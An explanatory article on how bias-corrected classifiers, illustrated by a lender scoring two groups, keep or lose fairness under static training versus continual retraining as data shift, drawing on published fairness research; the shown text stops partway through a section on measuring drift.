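# Training a fair classifier once or retraining it continually when the data change

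## What do static training and continual retraining mean for a classifier corrected for bias?

A classifier is a rule, usually learned from past cases, that sorts new cases into categories. Banks use classifiers to decide on loan applications, hospitals to identify patients at risk of a disease, and some American courts to rate a defendant's chance of reoffending. A rule learned from past cases can reproduce past inequality, so that one group fares worse than another. Developers can correct for this with methods called bias mitigation, but they normally make and check the correction on the data they have at the time. People and economies then change, and a classifier that treated two groups alike at launch may not do so two years later.

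Under static training, a developer trains the model once, makes any bias correction then, and uses the result unchanged. Under continual retraining, the developer retrains the model and repeats the correction whenever a new batch of data arrives. A batch is the data from one period, such as a month or a year. Google's *Production ML systems*, teaching material for developers, calls continual retraining "dynamic training" and describes a trade-off between effort and staleness. A static model needs to be built and tested only once, but it can become outdated. For example, a model that predicts who buys flowers, trained on data from July and August, will work for some months and then fail around Valentine's Day.

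A classifier corrected for bias can become outdated, and so can the correction. The example here is a lender that approves or refuses applicants from two groups, A and B.

### The lender's classifier and its errors

The lender's records of old loans show each borrower's income, debts and employment (the features), the borrower's group, and whether the borrower repaid (the label, which is positive for repayment and negative for default). A learning algorithm uses these records to fit a model that estimates each new applicant's probability of repayment as a score between 0 and 1. The lender picks a threshold, say 0.7, and approves everyone who scores at or above it. With a higher threshold, fewer borrowers default, but the lender refuses more people who would have repaid.

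Four quantities describe how this works out within a group:

- Prevalence: the share of applicants who would repay.
- True positive rate: among those who would repay, the share the lender approves.
- False positive rate: among those who would default, the share the lender approves.
- Positive predictive value: among those the lender approves, the share who repay.

Calibration concerns the score, not the decision. If a score is calibrated, about 80% of the applicants who get 0.8 repay. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses a version for groups, in which the same score must correspond to the same chance of the outcome in both groups.

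Now suppose 50 people apply from each group, and 30 in group A would repay but only 10 in group B. (The example assumes we know who would repay, though a real lender never learns this about the people it refuses.) Suppose also that the lender approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would default, in both groups. It then makes 24 good loans and 4 bad ones in group A, for 28 approvals, and 8 good loans and 8 bad ones in group B, for 16 approvals.

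### Is the lender fair?

Whether the lender's decisions are fair depends on the measure. The demographic parity gap, the difference between groups in the share who receive a positive decision, is 24 percentage points (56% in group A and 32% in group B). The equal opportunity gap, the difference in true positive rates, is zero. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, and the lender meets it. The lender does not meet equal positive predictive value, since 86% of approved applicants in group A repay, compared with only 50% in group B.

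Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed equalized odds and equal opportunity in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* because they thought demographic parity was a poor standard. A lender can satisfy demographic parity by approving careful borrowers in one group and careless ones in the other, as long as the percentages match. Where repayment rates differ between groups, the standard rules out even a perfect predictor. Chouldechova is somewhat less critical of it, at least for hiring and university admissions, where equal proportions may be desirable or legally required.

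The measures usually cannot all hold at once, because that requires the two groups to repay at the same rate. If the rates differ, a lender that approves the same share of good risks and the same share of bad risks in both groups will approve a larger share of the group with more good risks, and a larger share of the people it approves in that group will repay.

Chouldechova puts the conflict between error rates and predictive value into one equation, where *p* is prevalence, PPV the positive predictive value, and TPR and FPR the true and false positive rates:

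FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

If two groups have the same positive predictive value and true positive rate but different base rates *p*, their false positive rates must differ. Chouldechova's example was COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants. In data from Broward County, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. The score had roughly equal predictive value for both groups, so its error rates had to be unequal. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related result for calibrated scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. When a classifier is used for several years, a change in the population can create a gap between the groups on one measure while the gap on another stays at zero.

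Because a gap is a single number, it also doesn't show which group's rate changed. Many studies report its absolute size, so if a ten-point advantage for group A becomes a ten-point advantage for group B, the reported gap stays the same. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, add that an update can shrink the gap in true positive rates by lowering the better-off group's rate, without helping either group. They therefore recommend reporting each group's rates alongside the gap.

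### Where a correction can act

Bias mitigation can act on the data, on the training, or on the finished model. The lender could alter or reweight its old loan records before training. It could add a penalty to the training procedure that trades some accuracy for a smaller gap. Or it could leave the model unchanged and use different thresholds, say 0.7 for group A and 0.6 for group B. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) covers 341 publications, of which 123 worked on the data, 212 on the training and 56 on the finished model, with some counted more than once.

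Hardt and colleagues designed the threshold method to leave an existing training pipeline unchanged. It needs only scores, group membership and known outcomes. But the lender must use an applicant's group when making a decision, and anti-discrimination law makes that awkward in many places.

Any correction for bias is estimated from a particular set of records, wherever it acts. Reweighing is the clearest example because it consists of only four numbers.

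### Reweighing

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, describe reweighing as a gentler alternative to changing people's labels. Every training example keeps its label and receives a weight, and the algorithm then counts some examples for more and others for less. The weight depends only on the person's group and label:

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

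The weight is how often a combination of group and label would occur if the two were statistically independent, divided by how often it does occur. For example, if half of all applicants are in group A and 40% of all applicants repay, independence would mean that 20% of applicants are in group A and repay. If the real figure is 30%, the weight for these applicants is 0.20 / 0.30, or 0.67.

| Group and outcome | First batch: people | Weight | People × weight | Later batch: people | Correct weight |
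|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, repaid | 30 | 0.67 | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| A, defaulted | 20 | 1.5 | 30 | 30 | 1 |
| B, repaid | 10 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| B, defaulted | 40 | 0.75 | 30 | 30 | 1 |

After weighting, 40% of each group counts as having repaid, so group and label are no longer linked in the training data. The lender needs to know people's groups to train the classifier but not to decide on a new applicant. The method works with any learning algorithm that accepts weights, as the information sheet in *BiMi Sheets* (2025) notes. For algorithms that don't, Kamiran and Calders duplicate some records and drop others to reach the same proportions.

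The right-hand columns show a later batch in which 20 people in each group repay. Group and label are already independent in this batch, so every correct weight is 1. If the lender refitted its model on this batch but kept the old weights, 23% of group A and 64% of group B would count as having repaid. The old weights exactly removed a 40-point difference from the earlier batch, but they would add a 41-point difference in the opposite direction to this one. Continual retraining therefore has to repeat the correction as well as refit the model.

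Reweighing has limits even on the data used to compute the weights. It aims at demographic parity and does not directly address error rates. It also treats every difference in label rates between groups as something to remove. That makes sense for one of Kamiran and Calders's examples, an employment bureau whose records show employers favouring white men for senior posts. It is more debatable for a lender whose labels record actual repayment. *Achieving non-discrimination in prediction* (2017) also shows theoretically that removing discrimination from the training data alone cannot ensure its absence from the predictions.

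### Once, on a schedule, or on every batch

The simplest option is to train a model once, and that model can stay in use for a long time. Until regulators approved replacements in 2022, American mortgage lenders had to use credit-score models that dated from the early 2000s, as Liu (2026) notes in *Fairness Drift*. A lender can instead retrain on a schedule, for example every January even though new records arrive monthly, or retrain on every batch. It can also retrain only when it sees signs of a problem.

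Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compared several of these regimes on 1.35 million loans. They trained a static model on loans issued before 2010 and used it to score every year's loans up to 2018. They retrained another model every year. They also tested an intermediate option, recalibration, which adjusts the predicted probabilities to match observed outcome rates without refitting the model. They studied how retraining affects accuracy and cost but did not measure fairness.

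Retraining also requires a choice of how much past data to use. A growing window includes all data so far, while a sliding window includes only the most recent periods. Rahman and Tabassum used a three-year sliding window, so they trained their 2015 model on loans from 2012 to 2014. A growing window provides more examples, which matters most for small groups, but a sliding window removes outdated ones.

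The window affects the bias correction too. Suppose the lender pools the two batches in the table, for a total of 200 people. In group A, the weights become 0.8 for those who repaid and 1.2 for those who defaulted. In group B, they become 1.33 and 0.86. These weights balance the pool as a whole but neither batch on its own. In the newer batch, which needed no correction, 31% of group A and 51% of group B count as having repaid after weighting. A sliding window of one batch would have given weights of 1, but the classifier would have learned from half as many people.

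### Testing in order of time

Developers often test a classifier on a random sample held out from the training data. This is misleading when the records have dates, as loans do, because the model can learn from loans made after the ones in the test, which no real lender could do. *Adaptation Strategies for Automated Machine Learning on Evolving Data* (2020) explains that cross-validation, which repeats the random split several times, does not suit streaming data for the same reason.

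Sequential evaluation tests a model on each later batch in order of time. With a static model, the lender trains on the first year, then tests on the second, third and fourth. With a retrained model, the lender trains on the first year and tests on the second, then adds the second year to the training data, retrains and tests on the third. This cycle is called test-then-train. *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2025) describes a version that repeats the cycle for every record, but most fairness studies use whole batches. *Evaluating time series forecasting models* (2019) includes a variant with a gap between the training data and the test data. This would suit a lender because a loan made in December may take a year or more to default, so its label isn't available for training in January.

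In *ABCinML*, Almuzaini, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) sequentially evaluated three regimes: a model trained once without correction, a model trained and reweighed once, and a model retrained and reweighed on a growing window of data as each batch arrived. Sequential evaluation gives a gap for each period, and they argue that the average is a poor summary of these gaps. For example, yearly gaps of 3, 3, 3 and 19 points average 7, although no year had a gap of 7. They therefore also report the largest gap in any period and the typical change from one period to the next.

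To compare an updated model with its frozen original, Ceross and Zhu score the same people with both. These people must play no part in training or in any decision to update. The result is

*D* = average over periods of ( |gap of updated model| − |gap of frozen model| )

A negative *D* means that updating reduced the gap on average. Comparing the updated model's gap this year with the original model's gap at launch would not isolate the effect of updating, because the population has also changed since launch. Fairness drift, a term Liu credits to Davis and colleagues, is a change over time in a deployed system's gaps, whether they grow or shrink.

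### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The survey *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024) covers most of the kinds below. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) describes the version of prevalence shift that treats each group separately.

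- Covariate shift: the mix of features changes, while the chance of the outcome given the features stays the same. More self-employed people apply, and they repay as often as self-employed people did before.
- Prevalence shift: the share of true positives in a group changes, while positives and negatives in that group look the same as before.
- Concept shift: the chance of the outcome given the features changes. An income that used to be enough to carry a loan no longer is, because rents have risen.
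- Demographic shift: the groups' shares of the population change.
- Dependence shift: the link between group and outcome changes.

One batch can show several of these shifts together. In the lender's later batch, each group still supplies 50 applicants and 40 people in 100 still repay, but repayment no longer depends on group. That is a dependence shift, and also a prevalence shift if the characteristics of the people who repay in each group have not changed. A lender that tracked only the number of applicants from each group and total repayments would see no change.

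## Why can an unchanged model become unfair?

An unchanged model gives two loan applicants with the same features the same decision, even if one applies in its first year of use and the other in its fifth. Its approval rate or error rates for a group can still change, because a different mix of people may apply, or the same kind of people may repay more or less often than they used to.

The type of change determines which fairness measure fails. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) lists conditions under which two of the gaps stay the same. The demographic parity gap doesn't change if the mix of features within each group doesn't change. The equalized odds gap doesn't change if, within each group, the mix of features stays the same among people with a positive label and among people with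 a negative label. Either condition can hold without the other.

In this version of the lender example, 100 people from each group apply, and 40 in each group would repay. The lender approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would default, which makes 32 good loans and 12 bad ones per group. The groups are equal on every measure. The table shows how each of four changes affects group B when it happens alone and group A stays the same.

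| Change in group B | Approval rate | True positive rate | False positive rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (same as group A) | 44% | 80% | 20% | 73% |
| Prevalence rises from 40% to 60% | 56% | 80% | 20% | 86% |
| More applicants with thin credit records | 36% | 60% | 20% | 67% |
| Rents rise, so some good risks become bad ones | 44% | 75% | 29% | 55% |
| Twice as many people apply | 44% | 80% | 20% | 73% |

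### Prevalence shift

A group's approval rate is a weighted average of its true and false positive rates. With prevalence *p*,

approval rate = *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR

At a prevalence of 0.4, this gives 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44 in both groups. If group B's prevalence rises to 0.6, its approval rate becomes 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. The demographic parity gap grows from zero to 0.12, although equalized odds still holds. The positive predictive values also differ now, because 48 of every 56 people approved in group B repay (0.86), compared with 32 of every 44 in group A (0.73).

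Asiaee and Aryan prove that a classifier that satisfies equalized odds still satisfies it after a pure prevalence shift. By definition, such a shift changes the share of people in each group who would repay, but not the features of those who would repay or those who would default. A score depends only on a person's features and group, so the scores of repayers and defaulters in each group keep the same distributions. The share above any threshold therefore stays the same, even if the lender uses a different threshold for each group.

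The approval rate changes linearly with prevalence, with a slope of TPR − FPR. In the example, each extra percentage point of prevalence adds 0.6 points to the approval rate. Positive predictive value does not change linearly. With the same error rates, a rise in prevalence from 5% to 10% increases it from 17% to 31%, but a rise from 60% to 65% adds only 2 points. A small change in prevalence can therefore open a large gap in predictive value when the positive outcome is rare, as in disease screening.

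Asiaee and Aryan also prove that a useful classifier cannot satisfy demographic parity at two different sets of prevalences unless the changes happen to cancel. Parity requires equal approval rates at the old prevalences and again at the new ones. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves

(change in *p* for A) × (TPR − FPR for A) = (change in *p* for B) × (TPR − FPR for B)

Each side of the equation is the change in one group's approval rate. If only group B's prevalence changes, the left side is zero, so parity holds only if TPR and FPR are equal in group B. The model would then approve good and bad risks in that group equally often, which makes it useless there. If the two prevalences move in opposite directions and the model does better than chance in both groups, the approval rates also move in opposite directions and cannot stay equal. To restore parity, the lender would have to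 change its thresholds, as Asiaee and Aryan propose.

Changing both prevalences by the same ratio isn't enough to preserve parity, although a remark in the same paper gives this as a looser condition. Suppose the score is less accurate for group B, with a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.35, and that only 20% of group B would repay. The approval rate is 0.44 in both groups, so parity holds. If both prevalences then rise by half, to 60% in group A and 30% in group B, the approval rates become 0.56 and 0.485, a gap of 7.5 points. To keep parity, group B's prevalence would have had to rise to about 47%.

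Equal predictive value is similarly fragile. Rearranging Chouldechova's equation gives

PPV / (1 − PPV) = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × (TPR / FPR)

Predictive values that are equal at launch stay equal under prevalence shift only if the odds of repayment, *p* / (1 − *p*), change by the same factor in both groups.

Asiaee and Aryan tested their formulas on synthetic data, varying the prevalences from 10% in one group and 70% in the other to the reverse. The equalized odds gap stayed at about 0.03 throughout, while the demographic parity gap ranged from near zero to over 0.2. On the Adult dataset, where a model predicts income and the groups are men and women, an unadapted model had a demographic parity gap of 0.149 when they set the prevalences to 20% and 25%, and 0.216 at 8% and 45%.

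Asiaee and Aryan created the shifts in the Adult data by resampling people within each combination of group and label, which guarantees that positives and negatives look the same as before. The experiments confirm the algebra, but they do not test whether positives and negatives stay the same when prevalence changes in practice. Asiaee and Aryan consider this assumption most plausible when baseline risk changes, for example when a disease becomes more common in one group but has the same symptoms. It is less plausible for a lender after a factory closes. Some people with spotless records will then default, so defaulters will have better records than before. The lender will approve a larger share of them, and the false positive rate will rise in whichever group worked at the factory.

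### Covariate shift

Covariate shift can break equal opportunity as well. Suppose group B contains salaried applicants with long credit records and self-employed applicants with thin ones, and both are equally likely to repay. Among those who would repay, the lender approves 90% of the salaried and 50% of the self-employed, because a thin record makes it harder to recognise someone who would repay.

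At launch, 75% of group B is salaried, and the group's true positive rate is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8, the same as group A's. Some years later only 25% is salaried, and the rate is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.6. The lender treats each type as before, and nobody's chance of repaying has changed, but the equal opportunity gap is now 20 points. If the false positive rate is 20% for both types, group B's approval rate also falls from 44% to 36% and its positive predictive value from 73% to 67%, so the model becomes unfair on those measures too.

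Group B's prevalence is still 40%, so a lender that tracked only repayment rates would see no change. The groups had equal true positive rates at launch only because a high rate for one type offset a low rate for the other. A correction that equalises group averages can leave these differences between types in place, and the averages then depend on the mix of types.

A model can stay accurate when the data change and still be unfair. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift*, simulated a classifier that diagnoses flu from body temperature, risk of exposure and age group. The data came from sites that differed in how well they measured temperature and in how many children they saw. A standard classifier lost accuracy as the sites became more different. A second classifier used only exposure and age, whose relation to flu was the same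 everywhere. Its accuracy stayed stable, but it violated equalized odds between children and adults more than the standard classifier did. Adding a fairness constraint at the original site gave a model that stayed accurate and fair. This worked because the researchers knew which measurements would change and could leave them out, but a lender usually doesn't know this in advance.

### Concept shift

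Under concept shift, the relationship between features and outcomes changes. Suppose rents rise where members of group B live, and 8 of the 32 approved applicants in group B who would have repaid now default. Their applications look the same as before, so the lender still approves 44 people in each group, and demographic parity holds exactly. But only 24 of the 44 approved in group B repay, so the positive predictive value falls from 73% to 55%. The true positive rate falls to 75%, since 24 of the 32 people who would still repay get a loan. The false positive rate rises to 29%, since 20 of the 68 who would now default get one.

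Concept shift can thus break equalized odds while leaving demographic parity intact, which is nearly the opposite of what prevalence shift does. A lender that audited only its decisions would miss the problem, because detecting it requires comparing decisions with outcomes.

Papers define "concept shift" differently. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) uses it for a change in any conditional distribution, such as the distribution of features given the outcome. Under this wider definition, concept shift can also cause demographic parity to fail.

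### Changes in group size

If twice as many people apply from group B and they resemble earlier applicants, the group's rates don't change, so the gaps between the groups stay the same on every measure discussed so far.

This seems to conflict with Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022), who write in *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* that earlier methods' assurances often fail when some subgroups become more or less common. The apparent conflict comes from which groups change size. If a lender compares men with women, and the share of older people among the women grows, the women's rates become averages over a new age mix. The change from salaried to self-employed applicants works the same way.

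The measured gap can also depend on the sizes of the groups, because some researchers compare each group with the whole population instead of with the other group. If the lender approves 56% of group A and 32% of group B, and the groups are the same size, the overall rate is 44% and each group is 12 points away from it. If group B shrinks to a fifth of all applicants, the overall rate rises to 51%, and group B is now 19 points below it. The difference between the groups is still 24 points, and the lender treats applicants the same way as before.

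### When the link between group and outcome changes

Roh, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts*, study dependence shift, which they call correlation shift. They measure the link between group and label with Pearson's correlation coefficient, which for a label *y* and a group *z* that are each 0 or 1 is

ρ = [P(*y*=1, *z*=1) × P(*y*=0, *z*=0) − P(*y*=1, *z*=0) × P(*y*=0, *z*=1)] / √[P(*y*=1) × P(*y*=0) × P(*z*=1) × P(*z*=0)]

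They prove that ρ is proportional to the difference in prevalence between the groups if the overall share of positives and the group sizes stay fixed. In the lender's first batch of old loans, 60% of group A and 20% of group B repaid, so ρ is 0.41. In the later batch, 40% of each group repaid, so ρ is zero.

A classifier can become unfair when the correlation falls, even though the groups' outcomes are becoming more alike. Roh and colleagues give a toy example in which this happens to a classifier with perfect demographic parity. Suppose the lender approves 40% of each group in the first batch by being strict with group A (true positive rate 0.6, false positive rate 0.1) and lenient with group B (0.8 and 0.3). If prevalence then moves to 40% in both groups and nothing else changes, the lender approves 30% of group A and 50% of group B. The groups now repay equally often, but their approval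 rates differ by 20 points because the model still compensates for the earlier difference in repayment.

Roh and colleagues show that, when overall prevalence and group sizes are fixed, a higher correlation between group and label means a worse trade-off between accuracy and demographic parity. If the correlation later falls, a model trained when it was high also loses accuracy to a correction that is no longer needed.

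The researchers trained a classifier with an existing fairness method and tested it on synthetic data in which the difference in prevalence was half as large as in training. Its demographic parity disparity, measured against the overall approval rate, was 0.048, compared with 0.003 when the same method was trained on data that matched the test data. On COMPAS, the figures were 0.038 and 0.012. When the difference in prevalence in the synthetic data fell to a tenth of its original size, the old model's disparity rose to 0.108. The researchers again produced these shifts by resampling. Their own method adjusts the training data to the expected correlation.

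If the groups' outcomes move further apart, the problem is different. Roh and colleagues prove that a model can keep both its demographic parity gap and its equalized odds gaps within a tolerance ε only if

(difference in prevalence) × (TPR − FPR) ≤ 2ε

For a model with TPR − FPR of 0.6, the smallest tolerance that can be met on both measures is 3 points when prevalence differs by 10 points between groups, and 12 points when it differs by 40. A lender that promised to stay within 5 points on both measures could therefore find that no model of the same accuracy, even a newly trained one, meets that tolerance.

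### How large can the gap become?

A developer who can put a limit on how much the population will change can also put a limit on how unfair the model will become. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, derive such limits for a fixed model by considering the worst shift within a given size. For prevalence shift with two groups, the limit on demographic parity is

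later gap ≤ gap at launch + *B*(A) × |TPR − FPR in A| + *B*(B) × |TPR − FPR in B|

Here *B* is the largest change in prevalence that the developer thinks possible in each group. If the lender expects changes of up to 20 points in either direction, the bound is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.24. The true gap reaches 0.24 if one group's prevalence rises by 20 points and the other's falls by 20. If only one changes, the gap is 0.12, and if both rise by 20 points, it is zero. The bound uses the size of each change but not its direction, so it is exact in the first case and far too high in the last. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated population whose prevalences changed over time.

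The bound also grows with TPR − FPR. The better a model separates good risks from bad ones, the more its approval rates change with prevalence, and the more demographic parity it can lose.

For covariate shift, the bound on demographic parity is

later gap ≤ gap at launch + √[*a*(A) × (1 − *a*(A)) × *V*(A)] + √[*a*(B) × (1 − *a*(B)) × *V*(B)]

where *a* is a group's approval rate at launch. To find *V*, take each combination of features and divide how common it is now by how common it was at launch. *V* is the variance of this ratio, calculated over the people who applied at launch, and is zero if the mix hasn't changed. The term *a* × (1 − *a*) is largest at an approval rate of 50%, so a lender that approves nearly everyone or nearly no one has less to fear.

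This bound can be very loose. In the covariate shift example, salaried applicants become a third as common in group B and self-employed applicants three times as common, which gives a *V* of 1.33. The bound allows a demographic parity gap of 57 points, but the actual gap is 8. The bound is so much larger because it must hold even for the worst possible model, which approves exactly the people whose type is becoming less common, and the lender's model is much less sensitive to the shift.

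For equal opportunity under covariate shift, Chen and colleagues start from a range for each group's true positive rate. The gap is largest when the rates are at the ends of their ranges. In the example, group A's rate is fixed at 80% and group B's must lie between 50% and 90% whatever the mix of types, so the gap cannot exceed 30 points. This limit is much more useful, but it requires the lender to know about the two types.

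Chen and colleagues also compared the bounds with real changes, using about 1.6 million records from the American Community Survey. Their classifiers predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and they measured fairness between men and women. Between 2014 and 2018, the share of people earning more than $50,000 changed more than any of the features, so the researchers applied the prevalence bound to models trained on each state's 2014 data and used in 2018. The bound was higher than the actual increase in the demographic parity gap but of the same order of magnitude. They also moved models between states in the same year. Features differed more than the label between states, so they used the covariate bound. For demographic parity, that bound was useful only for some thresholds.

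A developer can therefore use a bound of this kind as a warning that a model might fail, but not to predict how large the failure will be. The bound also depends on the developer's guess about how far the population will move. Chen and colleagues point out that when both shifts occur, a developer can't add the prevalence bound to the covariate bound without knowing what the population looked like between the two shifts.

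### Several shifts at once

Shifts often occur together. Schrouff and colleagues trained a model to recognise skin conditions from photographs sent to an American teledermatology service and tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia. The largest difference in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 percentage points in the American data and 12.86 percentage points in the Colombian data.

They then tested which parts of the data had changed. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 instead of 40. Some conditions occurred at different rates among patients of the same age and sex, and the photographs differed even among patients with the same condition, age and sex. Because all three had changed, the data met none of the requirements for a gap to stay the same. The comparison is between two places, not two periods, but a new camera or clinic could change patients, conditions and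 images together in the same way.

In a second test, they trained a model on records from general units to predict long stays in intensive care, then applied it to cardiac units. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both kinds of unit. But the model was less accurate for patients aged 45 to 64 than for others in the general units, and more accurate for them in the cardiac units.

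### Why exact parity leaves no margin

A model corrected to exact parity can become less fair after launch simply because the gap between the two groups' rates started at zero, its smallest possible value. Any shift in the data that moves the two rates by different amounts will widen that gap. If the model had started with a 5-point advantage for group A, such a shift could widen the gap or narrow it.

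A model that is allowed a small gap may still have no room for the data to change. Suppose the lender tolerates a gap of 5 points. When closing the gap reduces accuracy, training tends to produce a model with a gap of exactly 5 points on the training data. If group A has the advantage, even a slight rise in its prevalence then breaks the limit. If the model had started with no gap, one group's prevalence could have risen by 8 points before the gap reached 5.

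Even if the data don't shift, a model that only just meets a fairness limit on its training data will probably violate it on new data. Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, explain that training can overfit the fairness constraint to chance features of the sample, just as it can overfit the labels. They say developers should expect slight violations on fresh data from the same population. This is a problem when the limit is set by law, as with the American 80% rule, under which one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the other's. They reduce the problem by fitting the model on one dataset and using another to set the strength of the constraint.

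Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared ordinary training with three fairness methods on COMPAS, with gender as the group. All four produced models that were less fair on new data than on the training data, especially when there was little training data. Some fairness methods narrowed this difference slightly, while others widened it, in certain cases to twice that of ordinary training. Fairness measured on the training data can therefore make a correction look more successful at launch than it is.

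The size of the smallest group matters most. Laakom and colleagues derive a limit on the loss of demographic parity. For a given total number of people, this limit is lowest when the groups are the same size. One changed decision moves the approval rate by 2 percentage points in a group of 50, but by only 0.2 points in a group of 500. Chance also affects later measurements. If a lender approves 44% of both groups in the long run, the gap it measures in a batch with 50 people per group has a standard error of about 10 points. The 12-point gap from the prevalence example would be hard to tell from noise in such a batch.

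A developer can build in a margin by training a model to stay fair on many reweighted versions of the training data as well as the original. *Ensuring Fairness Beyond the Training Data* (2020) compared a classifier trained this way with other fair classifiers. It was mostly about as fair as the others on the test data but somewhat less accurate, so the lender would have lower accuracy from the first day, whether or not the population ever changed.

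## Do corrected models lose their fairness after deployment?

Some corrected models stay fair for years, while others develop large fairness gaps as soon as they are used on new data. Researchers test this by correcting a model on one set of data and then applying it, unchanged, to people from a later period or another place. The results vary with the correction, the fairness measure and the population, and the amount of change in the data predicts them poorly.

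### Later years and other places

An early test on American census data found almost no loss of fairness over four years. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) trained a model on nationwide records from 2014 to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and tested it on each year up to 2018. They did the same with three corrected versions, one that altered the data, one that constrained the training, and one that used different thresholds for different groups. All the models became slightly less accurate over time, but their demographic parity gaps stayed essentially constant. The pattern was similar for equal opportunity, and for four other tasks, such as predicting who has a job or public health insurance.

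This stability means little for the correction that alters the data, because that correction barely reduced the gap to begin with. In a nationwide comparison, it narrowed the gap between white and Black people only from 17.7 points to 16.6, while the threshold method narrowed it to 0.3. A model brought to parity by the threshold method still met the standard in 2018, which is much better evidence that fairness can last after deployment.

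Moving a model between states gave less predictable results. A model corrected to parity in one state often had a gap in another, and both accuracy and fairness could change in either direction. Ding and colleagues did not explain why models were more stable over time than across places. Perhaps the states differ from each other more than the country changed in four years. A national average can also hide local changes. Chen and colleagues, whose state-by-state models covered the same survey and years, did find that gaps between men and women grew.

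Newer data don't necessarily produce a fairer model. Ding and colleagues trained one uncorrected model on 1994 data and another on 2018 data, which had about 32 times as many records. The difference in true positive rates between white and Black people was 11.5 percentage points for the older model and 14.8 for the newer one.

Schrouff and colleagues adjusted their intensive care model to satisfy equalized odds across age groups in the general units. When they applied it to the cardiac units, it was less fair than the model without the adjustment.

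| | General units | Cardiac units |
|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds gap without correction | about the same as in cardiac units | 0.05 |
| Equalized odds gap with correction | 0.00001 | 0.16 |
| Largest accuracy gap without correction | 7 points | about 7 points |
| Largest accuracy gap with correction | 0.8 points | 11.4 points |

The uncorrected model disadvantaged patients aged 45 to 64 only in the general units, so a correction that helps them there probably helps them too much in the cardiac units. Correcting for demographic parity nearly eliminated the gap in the general units but didn't help in the cardiac units either, where it slightly increased the gap, to 0.078.

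Both sets of patients came from the same hospital and the same years, so this tests a change of place. In *Analysing the Impact of Data Distribution Shifts on Model Fairness*, Motta, Li and colleagues used 2,000 synthetic loan records to construct an example of a change over time. At first, age and income are unrelated, and a model that uses only income approves older and younger people equally often. Later, older people tend to have lower incomes, and age itself also affects who should get a loan. The unchanged model then becomes less accurate and less fair.

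### Seven corrections on five datasets

Deho, Bewong and colleagues (2024) ran a much broader test in *Is it Still Fair?*, comparing seven fairness algorithms with four ordinary learning algorithms. Three of the seven change the data (suppression, reweighing and the disparate impact remover), two change the training (the prejudice remover and adversarial debiasing), and two change the decisions of a finished model (equal odds and calibrated equal odds). Each method that changes the data or the decisions can be combined with any of the four ordinary algorithms, so there were 22 corrected models in all.

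| Dataset | Records | Prediction | Groups differ in | Later data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University course 1 | 1,427 | Pass or fail | Citizenship | Years just before the pandemic, then 2020 |
| University course 2 | 1,246 | Pass or fail | Citizenship | Years just before the pandemic, then 2020 |
| Bank fraud | 319,672 | Fraud or no fraud | Age | Months 6 and 7, after training on months 0 to 2 |
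| Adult | 45,063 | Income above $50,000 | Gender | Two artificially altered copies |
| COMPAS | 6,172 | Reoffending within two years | Race | Two artificially altered copies |

To set a baseline, Deho and colleagues trained and tested each model 200 times on random splits of the earliest data. They then trained each model on 200 resampled versions of that data and tested it on both later datasets. They used seven fairness measures that compare groups and three that concern individuals, for example whether similar people get the same decision.

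No corrected model stayed both fair and accurate on every dataset and measure. The prejudice remover, which adds a penalty during training when predictions depend on group, was the steadiest. On the bank data, it came close to perfect equalized odds in every period and lost little accuracy, but this was an easy test because the four most important features hardly changed and fraud was equally common in both age groups. Deho and colleagues report that the method was relatively robust on the other datasets too. They note that this partly contradicts an earlier comparison, in which methods applied to the finished model were the most robust to errors in the data.

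The largest reported gap comes from the first university course. The model there used boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees, trained on data corrected with the disparate impact remover. Its negative predictive value, the share of students predicted to fail who really do fail, differed by as much as 28 points between the groups.

In the second course, the same combination had the largest demographic parity gap of the models compared, both in the earliest data and just before the pandemic, but the smallest in 2020. A developer who chose a model by its fairness at launch would therefore have rejected the one that was fairest in 2020.

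The learning algorithm also affected fairness. On the bank data, Deho and colleagues applied the disparate impact remover and then trained different algorithms on the corrected data. Boosted trees were the fairest. A random forest disadvantaged the group that the correction was meant to protect, while a support vector machine favoured it. A developer who switches algorithms therefore has to test the correction again, even if the data haven't changed.

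### Why the size of the drift did not predict the damage

Deho and colleagues measured how far each feature had drifted with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 if two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. For an old distribution *P*, a new distribution *Q* and their average *M*, it is

distance = √{ [KL(*P*, *M*) + KL(*Q*, *M*)] / 2 }

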